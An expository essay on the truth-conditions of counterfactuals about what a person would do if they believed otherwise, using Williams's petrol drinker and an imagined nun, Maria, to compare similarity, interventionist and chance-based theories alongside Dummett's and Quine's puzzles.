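# What a person would do or want if they believed otherwise: truth-conditions and the question of the same person

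## The question and the two cases

A counterfactual is a sentence about how things would be if something were true that is false, or that the speaker supposes is false. Many everyday counterfactuals are about belief. For example, a friend would turn down the job if she knew what the hours were like, or a voter would switch parties if he thought the other side could win. Philosophers disagree about what makes such claims true, and about whether all of them are true or false. These doubts are greater when the belief matters more to the person who holds it.

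Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, gave an easy case in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a glass of petrol, believing it is gin. Williams asked whether the man has a reason to drink it. He thought it natural to say that the man has none and only thinks he does, although if he does drink, his desire and his false belief together explain why. We can instead ask what the man would do if he believed the stuff was petrol, and it seems plain that he would put the glass down.

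Maria, an imaginary nun, has lived in her convent for thirty years. Her friendships, vows, work and sense of right and wrong all depend on her belief that God called her there. Someone who knows her says, "If Maria did not believe in God, she would leave the convent." The remark sounds reasonable, but it is hard to tell whether it is true.

The two cases differ in how much of the person's motivation depends on the belief. Williams calls everything in a person that can move him to act his "subjective motivational set". This includes desires, habits of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-running projects. The drinker wants to drink what is in this bottle only because of his mistake, but his desire for gin does not depend on it. Without the false belief, he would lose the desire for this bottle but keep his taste for gin, his wish not to be poisoned and the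 rest of his character, which are enough to settle what he does with the glass. Maria's belief is central, meaning that many of her other beliefs, desires and projects depend on it. Her loyalty to the other sisters grew out of a shared vocation, and her idea of what she owes to a promise is partly an idea about promises made to God. It is not obvious which of these would survive if she lost the belief, and whether she left would depend on what did.

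The contrast has limits. The drinker would put the glass down, but whether he would then open a beer or go to bed is no clearer than most things about Maria. And it is clear that Maria would fetch the key if she believed that the chapel was locked. Unlike the drinker's belief, Maria's need not be false, so asking what she would do without it does not assume that she would then see things more clearly.

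Williams saw that the easy treatment does not cover every case. He allows that a man can have a reason he does not know about, because of a fact that would move him if he knew it. But the relevance of the fact has to be "fairly close and immediate"; otherwise one says only that he *would* have a reason if he knew. Williams also finds an "essential indeterminacy" in what someone might come to want by thinking things through, with "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". Losing one's faith after thirty years is well toward the conversion end of that continuum.

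People nonetheless use these claims to judge what is good for someone. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes Cathy, who would very much like a cat if she did not falsely believe she was allergic to them. He takes this to suggest that a cat would make her life go better. Relatives and doctors use such claims when they consent on behalf of patients who cannot decide for themselves. We also blame a host less for pouring a guest petrol that he honestly believed was gin, because he would not have poured it had he known.

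### Conditionals and possible worlds

In "If Maria did not believe in God, she would leave the convent", the "if" part is the antecedent and the "would" part is the consequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) points out that the name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent can turn out to be true. A doctor might say that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has, and offer this as evidence that he did swallow it. A prioress could reason in the same way from Maria's behavior to the conclusion that Maria does not believe in God.

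Counterfactuals differ from indicative conditionals, which concern what is actually the case. The standard examples are about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. Similarly, "If Maria doesn't believe in God, she has hidden it well" is a safe remark about Maria as she actually is. "If Maria didn't believe in God, she would have hidden it well" is a doubtful claim about how well she could conceal her disbelief.

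Philosophers usually discuss these questions in terms of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea through a woman called Anne working at her desk. Her situation is part of a larger one in her house, and so on outwards to the situation that includes everything, which is the actual world. Each complete way things could have gone differently is another possible world. Among the worlds where Maria has no belief in God, there are some where she leaves and some where she stays. A claim about what she *would* do has to concern only some of these worlds, and the best-known theory picks those most similar to the actual one.

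### Four complaints

"Who can say?" is a natural response to the remark about Maria. It can express at least four complaints, and people often shift from one to another.

In one case, we simply don't know whether the claim is true. An example is "If Maria did not believe in God, she would tell her brother before she told the prioress." If Maria has a settled habit of taking bad news to her brother first, the claim may well be true even though nobody in the convent knows it. Old letters or a talk with the brother would help us find out.

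Another complaint is that the question is underspecified, so it has several readings with different answers until someone says more. In a well-known example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, the philosopher W. V. Quine asked whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War. A speaker thinking of Caesar's brutality will say the bomb, and one thinking of the weapons he knew will say catapults. "If Maria did not believe in God, she would leave the convent" is underspecified in the same way. The speaker may be imagining that she lost her faith last week, after a death, or that she lost it at nineteen, before she took any vows, in which case she would have no convent to leave. We cannot tell from letters to her brother which the speaker meant.

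Now suppose the speaker gives more detail: Maria finishes a certain book on the evening of the third of March and stops believing, and everything before that evening is just as it actually was. The speaker concludes, "Then she would leave before Easter." Suppose also that her attachments pull about equally each way, and that nothing in her or around her tips the balance. There may then be no fact about Maria or the world that makes it true that she would leave before Easter, or true that she would not. If so, the claim is indeterminate, meaning that it is neither determinately true nor determinately false, even with the reading fixed and all the facts known. Yael Loewenstein, in *Should We Be Skeptics or Contextualists About Counterfactual Conditionals?*, draws a similar distinction between an antecedent with too little detail and indeterminacy in the world itself. Philosophers disagree about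 whether there are any real cases of this kind.

The remaining complaint is that the claim is false. The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks this is true of nearly all ordinary "would" claims. Loewenstein explains his view with a woman called Sophie, who stays home from a parade in which Pedro Martinez dances on a float. It seems right that if Sophie had gone, she would have seen him dance. But she might have been looking at her phone when the float went by, or stuck behind someone tall. Hájek argues that if she might not have seen him, it is not true that she would have. Maria might likewise stay in the convent, say because she has no savings and the older sisters need her, so by the same reasoning "Maria would leave the convent" is false. We can truthfully say only that she would probably leave.

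Hájek's argument applies to the petrol drinker too. If he had believed that the glass held petrol, he might have fainted before he could put it down. So the argument cannot by itself explain why Maria's case seems so much worse than his. One reply to Hájek, from the philosophers Loewenstein calls contextualists, is that speakers in ordinary conversation ignore far-fetched possibilities. This supports the claim about the drinker, since fainting is far-fetched, but does little to support the claim about Maria, since a nun could quite plausibly lose her faith and stay. Loewenstein has doubts about several versions of this reply. If Sophie had gone to the parade and seen nothing, the person who said that she would see Pedro would admit to having been wrong, and would not protest that the claim covered only normal circumstances.

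### What "did not believe" covers

The Maria sentence is loose partly because of the words "not believe". Someone who does not believe in God may hold that there is no God, may have suspended judgment, or may never have thought about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "positive atheism" for affirming that God does not exist and "negative atheism" for merely lacking the belief, which covers both people who have never reflected on the matter and people who have reflected a great deal and found the evidence insufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* also records a wide sense of "atheism" that means only not believing, alongside the standard philosophical sense, the view that there are no gods.

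Suspending judgment is also more than having no opinion. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, observes that cavemen did not believe that the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it either. Even thinking about a question is not enough. In one of her examples, a man starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother once served on a jury, but the plumber calls him away and he drops the matter. He has considered the question and has no belief either way, but he has not suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspending judgment involves an attitude of its own, a kind of settled indecision.

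These would be very different lives for Maria. If she had grown up where nobody spoke of God, she would almost certainly not have become a nun, so it makes no sense to ask whether she would leave the convent. If she had suspended judgment, she might well stay and keep praying in case God was listening. If she had concluded that there is no God, she would have to believe that she had made her vows to nobody.

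English speakers tend to hear the last of these. "John doesn't believe that he will win" tends to convey that John believes he will lose. Linguists call this effect neg-raising, and Schiller, in *What's your opinion?*, finds it with "want" as well as "believe". Schwarz, in *On neg-raising*, notes that the effect often disappears when the speaker stresses the verb, as in "John doesn't *believe* that he will win." He ties this exception to outright denials and similar speech acts, so it is unclear how far it applies in an "if" clause, where nobody is denying anything. A speaker who wants a definite answer about Maria needs to say which state of mind they mean. It would also help to know whether she has lost her belief in God altogether or only her belief that God called her, since a nun could give up the second and keep the first.

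### Doing, wanting, and wanting for someone else

What Maria would do without her faith is a separate question from what she would want. She might want very much to leave but stay because she is nearly sixty and has nowhere to go. Or she might want to stay but leave because she could not bear to say prayers she thought were empty.

We can also ask what the unbelieving Maria would want *for her actual self*, who does believe. She might want to be out of the convent by the summer and still hope that nobody disturbs the believing Maria. She would know from the inside how happy that life is. Peter Railton's theory of a person's good depends on a similar distinction. As Zhuang (2025) states it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, the theory holds that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of that person would want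 the actual one to desire it. Railton's informed version has all the facts, whereas the unbelieving Maria only has a different belief, but in both cases one version of a person wants something for another.

The three answers are consistent for the petrol drinker. If he knew the glass contained petrol, he would put it down, he would want not to drink it, and he would want somebody to knock it out of the hand of his actual, mistaken self.

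### "He is not the man I married"

A friend of Maria's might reject the question by saying, "If she didn't believe in God, she wouldn't be Maria." This could mean that she would literally be someone else, or that she would be the same person with a different character. Similarly, a woman who says of her husband "he is not the man I married" means that he is the same man but his character has changed since the wedding.

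To be numerically identical is to be one and the same individual. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates this with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike and still be two, while a white ball that someone paints red is still the same ball. He says that the remark that a man is "no longer the same person" after an accident is about a single person whose character has changed. He adds that he might expect not to be the same person after his marriage, but that this would not make marriage death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, saying that a woman has become a different person presupposes that she is the same individual who existed before. She may have lost identity of character, which consists of the values, commitments and outlook that make someone who she is in the everyday sense.

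People without philosophical training seem to draw the same distinction when asked the right question. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues told participants about Phineas, a railroad worker whose head injury turns him from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Participants were readier to agree that the original man no longer existed when he had changed for the worse. But when asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and two bystanders, over 90 per cent answered "one", whichever way he had changed. The study does not show what people would say about Maria, because it concerns a change within a single life, while her case compares her actual life with one she does not lead. But it does suggest caution about taking "she wouldn't be Maria" literally.

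If the friend means that the woman would be numerically a different person, then nobody in the imagined situation is Maria, and the question of what *she* would do there has no answer. If the friend means that Maria's character would be gone, then the woman who stays or leaves is still Maria, but it is hard to say what she would be like.

Changes of character can matter a great deal even when nobody doubts that the person is the same. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that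 he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does ask. His wife may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from her promise. Parfit also suggests that a convict may deserve less punishment if his character now has little connection with his character when he committed the crime.

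## How similarity is meant to pick out the answer

Most philosophers who write about counterfactuals accept some version of a theory that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973. On this theory, we judge a counterfactual by supposing the antecedent true, changing no more than we have to, and seeing whether the consequent is then true. Stalnaker took the idea from a remark by Frank Ramsey about how people argue over an "if". Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, quotes Stalnaker's procedure, in which we add the antecedent to our stock of beliefs, make the adjustments that consistency requires, and consider whether the consequent is then true. We can use this procedure to decide when to accept a conditional, but to say what makes one true, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted stock of beliefs with a possible world.

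The two truth-conditions, with A for the antecedent and C for the consequent, are these:

- Stalnaker: the counterfactual is true just in case C holds at the A-world (a world where A is true) that is most similar to the actual world.
- Lewis: the counterfactual is true just in case some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

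If A is impossible, both philosophers count the counterfactual as true whatever C may be. Philosophers usually say "closest" for "most similar".

Lewis chose the more roundabout wording because he doubted that there is always exactly one closest world. Several might tie, or there might be none. For example, in worlds where a certain man is over seven feet tall, he might be an inch over, half an inch over, a third of an inch over, and so on without end, with each world closer to the actual one than the last. Hájek thinks this example counts against Lewis's rule. The rule implies that if the man were over seven feet tall, he would be less than an inch over, less than half an inch over, and so on for every fraction, but no height over seven feet meets all those conditions. Hájek concludes that Lewis should have accepted that there are always closest worlds, perhaps several, and required C to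 be true at all of them. This disagreement makes little difference to the cases of Maria and the drinker, so "the closest worlds" will do for both theories.

In the closest worlds where the drinker believes the glass holds petrol, he still likes gin and still does not want to be poisoned, since changing either would be a needless departure from how things are. He puts the glass down in all of them, so the counterfactual is true.

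### Which similarities count

Neither truth-condition specifies what makes one world more similar to ours than another. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, calls his own analysis "only a skeleton" and counts its vagueness as a virtue, because counterfactuals are vague too. He applies this to Quine's question of whether Caesar, in command in Korea, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Each answer is right in some contexts, because speakers with different purposes count different worlds as closest, but giving both together would be wrong.

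Grammar can also affect which facts we hold fixed. McHugh (2026), in *Change the Subject*, compares two sentences about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. "If Bizet had been Verdi's compatriot, they would both have been Italian" sounds true. "If Verdi had been Bizet's compatriot, they would both have been Italian" sounds false, although the two antecedents are true in the same circumstances. McHugh finds that we tend to change the subject of the "if" clause and keep the object as it is. Suppose Maria's brother is an atheist. "If Maria agreed with her brother about God" makes us picture Maria without her faith, while "If her brother agreed with Maria about God" makes us picture him as a believer.

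### Nixon and the button

Kit Fine showed in 1975 that taking "most similar" in its everyday sense, as overall resemblance to our world, gives wrong answers. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and he never pressed it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But a world where he presses the button, a wire fails and life goes on is far more like ours than one where the missiles destroy cities. If everyday resemblance determined which world is closest, the sentence would be false.

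Hájek adds an everyday case. After a long journey you reach an appointment a minute early. Among the worlds where you got lost, the one most like ours is one where you got lost very briefly, so it should be true that if you had got lost, you would still have arrived on time. But the route may have had a turning that drivers often miss, and missing it may add half an hour to the journey.

If similarity meant everyday resemblance, it would be just as easy to show that Maria would stay. A world where she silently stops believing but goes on singing the psalms and keeping the accounts looks more like ours than a world where she leaves. This would be true even if she had longed to leave for years and only her faith had stopped her.

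Lewis replied that the similarity that matters for counterfactuals is not the kind we judge offhand. To find the right kind, he compared several worlds where Nixon presses the button. He assumed determinism, under which two worlds that perfectly obey the same laws match at all times or at none. So a world that matches ours until just before Nixon presses the button must break one of our laws somewhere. Lewis calls such a breach a "miracle", though the world where it happens may have different laws from ours.

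The world that gives the right answer matches ours until a small miracle makes a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. He presses the button, the laws of nature hold from then on, and the missiles launch. Each rival world avoids either the miracle or the nuclear holocaust, but differs from ours in some other way. A world with no miracle at all has to differ from ours throughout its past. In another world, a second small miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. Life there goes on much as it does here, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, he is trembling, and there is less gin in his bottle. Finally, an enormous miracle might remove every trace of the deed, including the fingerprints, the memories, the click on the tape and the light that had left through the window. That world would then match ours exactly forever.

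Lewis saw that the holocaust world comes out closest if similarity has the following order of priorities:

1. Avoid large miracles, which are widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Make the region of exact match with actual fact as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local miracles.
4. Give approximate match of fact little or no weight, even in matters that people care about very much.

The cover-up world fails on the first priority, and the world with no miracle fails on the second. The world with the vanishing signal has an extra small miracle and gains only an approximate match, which carries almost no weight under the fourth priority. For the same reason, we can't conclude that Maria would stay just because her life would go on much as before if she kept her unbelief to herself.

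Lewis arrived at this order by working backwards from counterfactuals that he took to be true. He wrote that we should use what we know about counterfactuals to find the similarity relation, "not the other way around". This method needs cases on which people already agree. They agree about Nixon and would agree about the drinker, but nobody has a firm verdict on whether Maria would leave. We therefore cannot test a ranking against her case, and can only borrow one that works for other cases and hope that it still applies.

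### Reasoning back to the cause

Lewis wanted his ranking to explain why we usually keep the past fixed when we suppose that the present is different. In his example of an exception, borrowed from P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. So if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel. In that case Jack would be his usual generous self and would help.

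Backtracking is reasoning from the supposed request to a different yesterday, one with no quarrel. Lewis thought that such an argument is correct in the right setting, and that a cooperative listener will go along with it. The effect soon wears off, though. If someone asks whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask, we go back to thinking that he does not, because Jack would refuse him anyway. On this standard reading, if Jim asked for help, he would somehow have overcome his pride in spite of the quarrel. English often marks the backtracking reading with extra words, as in "there would *have to have been* no quarrel".

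Lewis had several reasons for excluding backtracking by default. When we reason about a different present, we freely rely on what we know about the past. His theory of causation also depends on the exclusion, since it explains causes and effects through counterfactuals and would otherwise let effects come before their causes. He also repeats Jonathan Bennett's point that we know far too little to work out how the whole past would have to differ. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases Lewis's similarity ranking does not keep the past fixed, because of how irreversible physical processes behave.

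People who hear the sentence about Maria tend to backtrack. She has believed for thirty years, so something would have to have happened for her not to believe now. Perhaps she found out that her bishop had covered up a crime. But that discovery might drive her out of the convent even if she kept her faith, and in that case we would learn little from her leaving about what her faith does for her. The drinker would also need some cause for believing that the glass held petrol, such as a label or a smell, but he would put the glass down whatever the cause.

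If we refuse to backtrack at all, we get absurdities of another sort. In Lewis's example, a match lies a foot from the striking surface. If someone had struck it at noon, and everything before noon had been exactly as it actually was, the match would have had to cross that foot in no time. Lewis therefore allows a short transition period before the antecedent, and he expects there may be no definite truth about how the transition would go.

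How far back history has to differ depends on the case. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Unspecific antecedents*, discusses Bennett's example "If the German army had reached Moscow on 15 August 1941", which requires us to imagine the war going differently for some time beforehand. The army was far away that morning, and there was only a tiny chance that a freak quantum event would put it on the outskirts of the city. If that had happened, the army would probably have met few defenders and the soldiers would have been baffled to find themselves there, but nobody who uttered the sentence would mean that. A nun who stopped believing between breakfast and lunch, with nothing leading up to it, would be just as baffled.

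### Three histories for Maria

If "she would leave" means that Maria would leave within a year from now, comparing three ways she might come to lack her belief shows how much depends on the transition.

In one history, Maria never believed in God. Her family did not talk about religion, and she became a teacher and never entered a convent. In another, she lost her faith over the past year. She read, doubted, and talked to her brother, until she could no longer pray. Her feeling that her vows bind her weakened along with her belief, and she has written to a school about a job. We can stipulate that she leaves the convent. In the last history, her belief vanished a moment ago and everything else in her mind is unchanged. She loves the other sisters, wakes before the bell, and feels that she must keep her promise, though she can no longer say to whom she made it. We can stipulate that she is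 bewildered, goes in to supper, and is still in the convent a year later.

Suppose we score each history out of ten, using invented numbers, for match of past, lawfulness and psychological coherence. The first two criteria come from Lewis. Psychological coherence, which measures how well a person's beliefs, feelings and habits fit together, is not on his list, but it is reasonable to include when the question is what a person would do.

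| History | Match of past | Lawfulness | Psychological coherence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never believed | 1 | 9 | 9 | Never enters the convent |
| Lost faith over the past year | 8 | 9 | 8 | Leaves |
| Belief vanished a moment ago | 10 | 7 | 2 | Stays |

Under determinism, no history is perfectly lawful, because each needs at least a small miracle to start it. The history in which the belief simply vanishes is the least lawful, because something must remove a deeply rooted belief while leaving everything around it unchanged.

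If match of past has a weight of 7, lawfulness 2 and coherence 1, the vanished belief scores 70 + 14 + 2 = 86, the year of doubt scores 56 + 18 + 8 = 82, and the life without belief scores 34. The vanished belief is the closest history, so "she would leave" is false. Moving four points of weight from match to coherence makes the weights 3, 2 and 5. The year of doubt still scores 82, but the vanished belief falls to 54 and the life without belief rises to 66. The year of doubt is now the closest history, so "she would leave" is true.

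If the weight on lawfulness stays at 2 and the weights on match of past and coherence add up to 8, the verdict changes when the weight on match of past falls below 6.5. If it falls below 1, the closest history is the one where Maria never became a nun, so she has no convent to leave. Someone interested in what her faith is doing for her now has good reason to put most of the weight on the past, while someone who wants to imagine a believable woman has equally good reason to put it on coherence.

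In Lewis's own ranking, no amount of success on a lower priority makes up for failure on a higher one, so it is stricter than a sum of scores. If the vanishing takes only a small miracle, it ranks first because it preserves the most exact match. But if Maria's belief is so bound up with her memories and habits that removing it cleanly would take changes all over her brain, the miracle may count as large, and the vanishing then loses on the first priority. Lewis's verdict on Maria may therefore depend on how brains store religious belief, which is not what her friends are arguing about.

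The drinker's counterfactual passes the same test. He might have known all evening that the bottle held petrol, smelled it a minute ago, or had the belief pop into his head as he lifted the glass. He puts the glass down in each history, so the answer is the same whatever weights we choose. Maria's counterfactual is underspecified because her histories end differently, and a speaker who says which history they mean removes at least that part of the difficulty.

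### Setting the belief from outside

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward offer a method that does not use overall similarity. It represents a situation as variables, with arrows from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one sets it to that value from outside, removes the arrows that lead into it, and follows the arrows that lead out. The outside cause is called an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that it need not be a human action.

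*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong 2022) sets out Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention on a variable. The intervention must make the variable independent of its usual causes, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be statistically independent of anything else that influences the outcome by a separate route.

Backtracking is impossible under these rules. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann point out in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning* that an intervention can change only the altered variable and its effects. If we intervene to make Jim ask for help, yesterday's quarrel still happened. "If Jim asked for help, there would have been no quarrel" would then be true only if there was in fact no quarrel, which is not how people mean it.

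The method works well for the drinker. We suppose he believes the glass contains petrol and ignore how he came to believe it. His other desires stay the same, and he puts the glass down.

For Maria, we first have to decide which beliefs to change. Her belief now and her belief thirty years ago are separate variables, and much of her loyalty to the sisters is an effect of the earlier one. If we remove only her present belief, that loyalty remains. If we remove her belief at every age, she never develops the loyalty or becomes a nun. The model gives a clear answer in each case, but it doesn't determine which case we should use.

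A further problem is that the value we set can cover more than one state. Dong describes an imaginary trial in which doctors use diet to keep one group of patients at a high level of total cholesterol and another at a medium level. The medium group gets 20 per cent less heart disease. This does not tell us what total cholesterol does to the heart, because total cholesterol has two main components, one harmful and one protective, and different mixtures of them give the same total. "Does not believe in God" is ambiguous in the same way, since it covers both denial and suspended judgment.

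Dong adds that an intervention can be ambiguous for one effect and clear for another. If the question were whether Maria could sincerely recite the creed, it would not matter which kind of unbelief we gave her.

Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that interventions on mental states are typically "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once, and "soft", meaning that they do not completely fix the value of the variable they target. A psychologist testing whether negative thoughts cause anxiety cannot easily reduce the thoughts without changing other things in the patient's mind. If anxiety then falls, one of those other changes may be responsible. Whatever took away Maria's belief would probably also affect her mood, her trust in the prioress and her confidence in her own judgment, and any of these changes could make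 her leave.

Defenders of the method can answer part of this. Eronen is mainly concerned with discovering causes, and Dong notes that an ideal intervention need only be conceivable. Nobody can double the distance between the earth and the moon, but we can use Newton's laws to work out what would happen to the tides if it doubled. So it does not matter that no psychologist could remove Maria's belief cleanly. However, Dong grants that rigorous laws are rare outside the physical sciences, and without them it is hard to say what a clean removal would lead to, or even what would count as one.

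Another answer, which Dong takes from Woodward, is that some accompanying changes should not count against an intervention. If a mental state consists in a brain state, changing the mental state also changes the brain state, and that second change is not a side effect. Something similar may hold between beliefs. Maria cannot stop believing in God and still believe that God hears her prayers, so losing the second belief is part of the change we asked for. Her trust in the prioress is different, because she could keep it without believing in God. Many other attitudes are hard to classify in either group, such as her sense that she still has some obligation because of the promise she made.

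Beliefs also have a special kind of cause, the believer's reasons. Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, wants to extend Woodward's approach to the mind and treats how reasons act as causes as a problem the extension has to solve. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, reports Campbell's view that the approach needs amending for psychology because it requires interventions to be "surgical". A surgical change to Maria's belief would cut it off from everything she has read, felt and argued about. Like the woman in the third history, she would lack the belief but have no grounds for lacking it. She might look again at the evidence that convinced her before and soon regain the belief.

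### Chances in place of similarity

Hájek thinks that philosophers should give up closest worlds altogether. He observes that the attractive logic of Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories does not depend on similarity. Their theories rightly block the inference from "if the drinker believed it was petrol, he would put it down" to "if he believed it was petrol *and wanted to die*, he would put it down". But they would block it just as well if they ranked worlds by size, ugliness or dissimilarity to ours, because the inference is blocked by considering only the highest-ranked worlds, whatever the ranking.

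Hájek thinks the mistake is to ignore the lower priorities once a higher one has decided the matter. He never clicked his fingers last year. By Lewis's second priority, the later the click, the more of the past matches exactly. So if he had clicked his fingers at some time last year, he would have done it at midnight on New Year's Eve, and the same would be true of everyone else who did not click theirs, which is absurd. Likewise, Lewis's ranking implies that if Maria had lost her faith at some time last year, she would have lost it at the very end of the year and had no time to get used to it.

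We can also ask when a tritium atom that has not decayed would have decayed if it had decayed last year. The ranking again favours the last moment, although the laws of decay make the last second of the year the least likely.

Unspecific antecedents cause trouble for a similar reason. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false to nearly everyone Hájek has asked, even though a world where we are in Rome may be much closer to ours than one where we are in Baghdad. People seem to require the consequent to be true in both cases. By the same standard, "If Maria had lost her faith, slowly or in an instant, she would leave" is false if she would stay after a sudden loss, however remote the world in which that happens.

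Hájek's alternative treats a counterfactual as a prediction made from an earlier time. We go back to what he calls a fork time, when the antecedent could still have come true or not, and ask what the chance of the consequent was, given the antecedent. The counterfactual is true exactly when that chance is 1. In symbols, the condition is

ch*ₜ*(C | A) = 1,

where ch*ₜ* is the chance at the fork time *t*. This time should come shortly before the antecedent, but not so shortly that things have to lurch into place. Hájek suggests, as a rule of thumb, that we tend to imagine a time when the antecedent had its best chance of coming true. For Nixon that might be the height of the Cold War during his presidency. For Maria it might be the winter after a close friend died.

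Requiring a chance of exactly 1 makes nearly all ordinary "would" claims false, as Hájek accepts. He adds that such claims are often *approximately* true, like the claim that France is hexagonal. Hannes Leitgeb, who defends a similar theory, requires only a very high chance. On either theory, we can say that if A had happened, C would have had a probability of 0.7, or of 0.2, and we often want to make claims like this about people.

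Suppose that the fork is one year ago. Maria then had a 2 per cent chance of losing her faith through reading and a 3 per cent chance of losing it through grief, and we can ignore other routes. If reading had done it, the chance that she would leave was 80 per cent. If grief had done it, the chance was 40 per cent, because she would have needed the sisters more. The chance that she would leave, given that she lost her faith, was then

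(0.02 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.4) ÷ 0.05 = 0.56.

We no longer have to decide whether a Maria who reads or a Maria who grieves is more like the actual one, because each route counts in proportion to its chance. The sudden vanishing counts for almost nothing because it hardly ever happens. With these invented numbers, "she would leave" is false by Hájek's rule, but "she would more likely than not leave" is true.

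We still have to choose a history, though. If we put the fork in Maria's childhood, most of the chance goes to lives in which she never becomes a nun. Schwarz remarks that accounts like this one look simple only once we have found the right chances, and that finding them takes judgment. He also doubts that people's understanding of counterfactuals follows the chances as closely as Hájek needs. Suppose you bet on red and I draw a green ball from an urn. Everyone has looked in the urn and knows that it had no yellow balls, so the chance of drawing one was zero. "If I had drawn a red or a yellow ball, you would have won" still seems to imply that you would have won with a yellow ball.

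It is also unclear what would make 0.56 the right figure for Maria. On one account of chance that Hájek mentions, a chance is a frequency in some suitable class of cases. We could count how many nuns leave after losing their faith, how many do so after thirty years in a convent, or how many do so when they are nearly sixty and have no savings, and we would probably get a different number each time. On another account, a chance measures a tendency in the thing itself. The figure would then depend on how strongly Maria, at the fork, was disposed to leave if she lost her faith, and it would be a fact about her even if no other nun had ever lost hers.

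## When no fact seems to settle the answer

In a 1959 article, the English philosopher Michael Dummett described a man called Jones, now dead, who never faced danger in his life. One person says that Jones was brave, meaning that he would have acted bravely if he had faced danger. Another says that Jones was not brave, meaning that he would not have. Dummett asked what could make either of them right, even though it seems that one of them must be.

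Dummett held that if "Jones was brave" is true, it must be true because of the kind of fact that would justify someone in saying it, such as how Jones behaved on some occasion. If nothing of that kind ever happened in Jones's life, he saw no reason to assume the remark is either true or false. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, a university handout on Dummett, describes two views of such a case. A behaviourist, who thinks statements about character are really about behaviour, will say it was neither true nor false that the untested person was brave. Many others regard brave behaviour as only the best evidence of bravery, and think the person either was or wasn't brave even though nobody found out which.

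### Something actual to make it true

Dummett's question assumes that if a counterfactual about a person is true, something about the actual world must make it true. The obvious candidate is a disposition, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way to certain conditions. A glass on a shelf would break if it fell on stone because of how its molecules are bonded. The petrol drinker would put his glass down because he already has a strong wish not to be poisoned.

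To settle whether Jones would have acted bravely in danger, we need some fact about him that we can describe without mentioning the danger he never met. If being brave just means that one would act bravely in danger, then we say the same thing twice when we say that he would have acted bravely because he was brave. Suppose he trained as a fireman, stayed calm through every drill, and retired before his first fire. That seems enough to make it true that he would have acted bravely in a fire. But if he was a clerk whose life never tested him even in small ways, we may find no such fact.

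Someone who believes in a hidden fact can reply that the clerk's brain had a definite structure, which would have produced one response or the other. That may be true, in which case there is an answer we don't know. But it is a guess about brains, and we can't establish it by insisting that every man is either brave or not. The guess is also easier to believe about a particular fire on a particular afternoon than about "danger" in general, since the same man might stay calm in a fire and freeze on a high ladder.

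Maria's case differs from the clerk's because many facts bear on it. She keeps promises and is fond of the other sisters, which would tend to keep her in the convent. She also hates pretending and has always wanted to teach, which would tend to make her leave. These tendencies are all real, but none settles how they would combine. If they balance exactly, the demand for something actual is not met, despite all we know about her.

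### Two composers and a tie

W. V. Quine gave the standard example of such a balance in 1950, using the composers Bizet and Verdi. One speaker concludes that if the two had come from the same country, Bizet would have been Italian, like Verdi. Another concludes that Verdi would have been French, like Bizet.

This antecedent gives the two men the same grammatical role, unlike McHugh's sentences about the same pair, so we can't tell from the grammar whose nationality to change. In a passage that the philosopher Rieger quotes, Quine wondered whether any coherent theory could decide between such sentences. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* explains that a world where both are Italian and a world where both are French seem equally close to ours. We can leave aside worlds where both are Spanish, because they change both men's nationalities when changing one is enough.

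On Lewis's theory, "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" is true only if some world where they are compatriots and Bizet is Italian is closer to the actual world than any world where they are compatriots and he is not. The world where both are Italian is no closer than the world where both are French, so the claim is false. "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would not have been Italian" is also false, because the world where both are French is no closer than the world where both are Italian.

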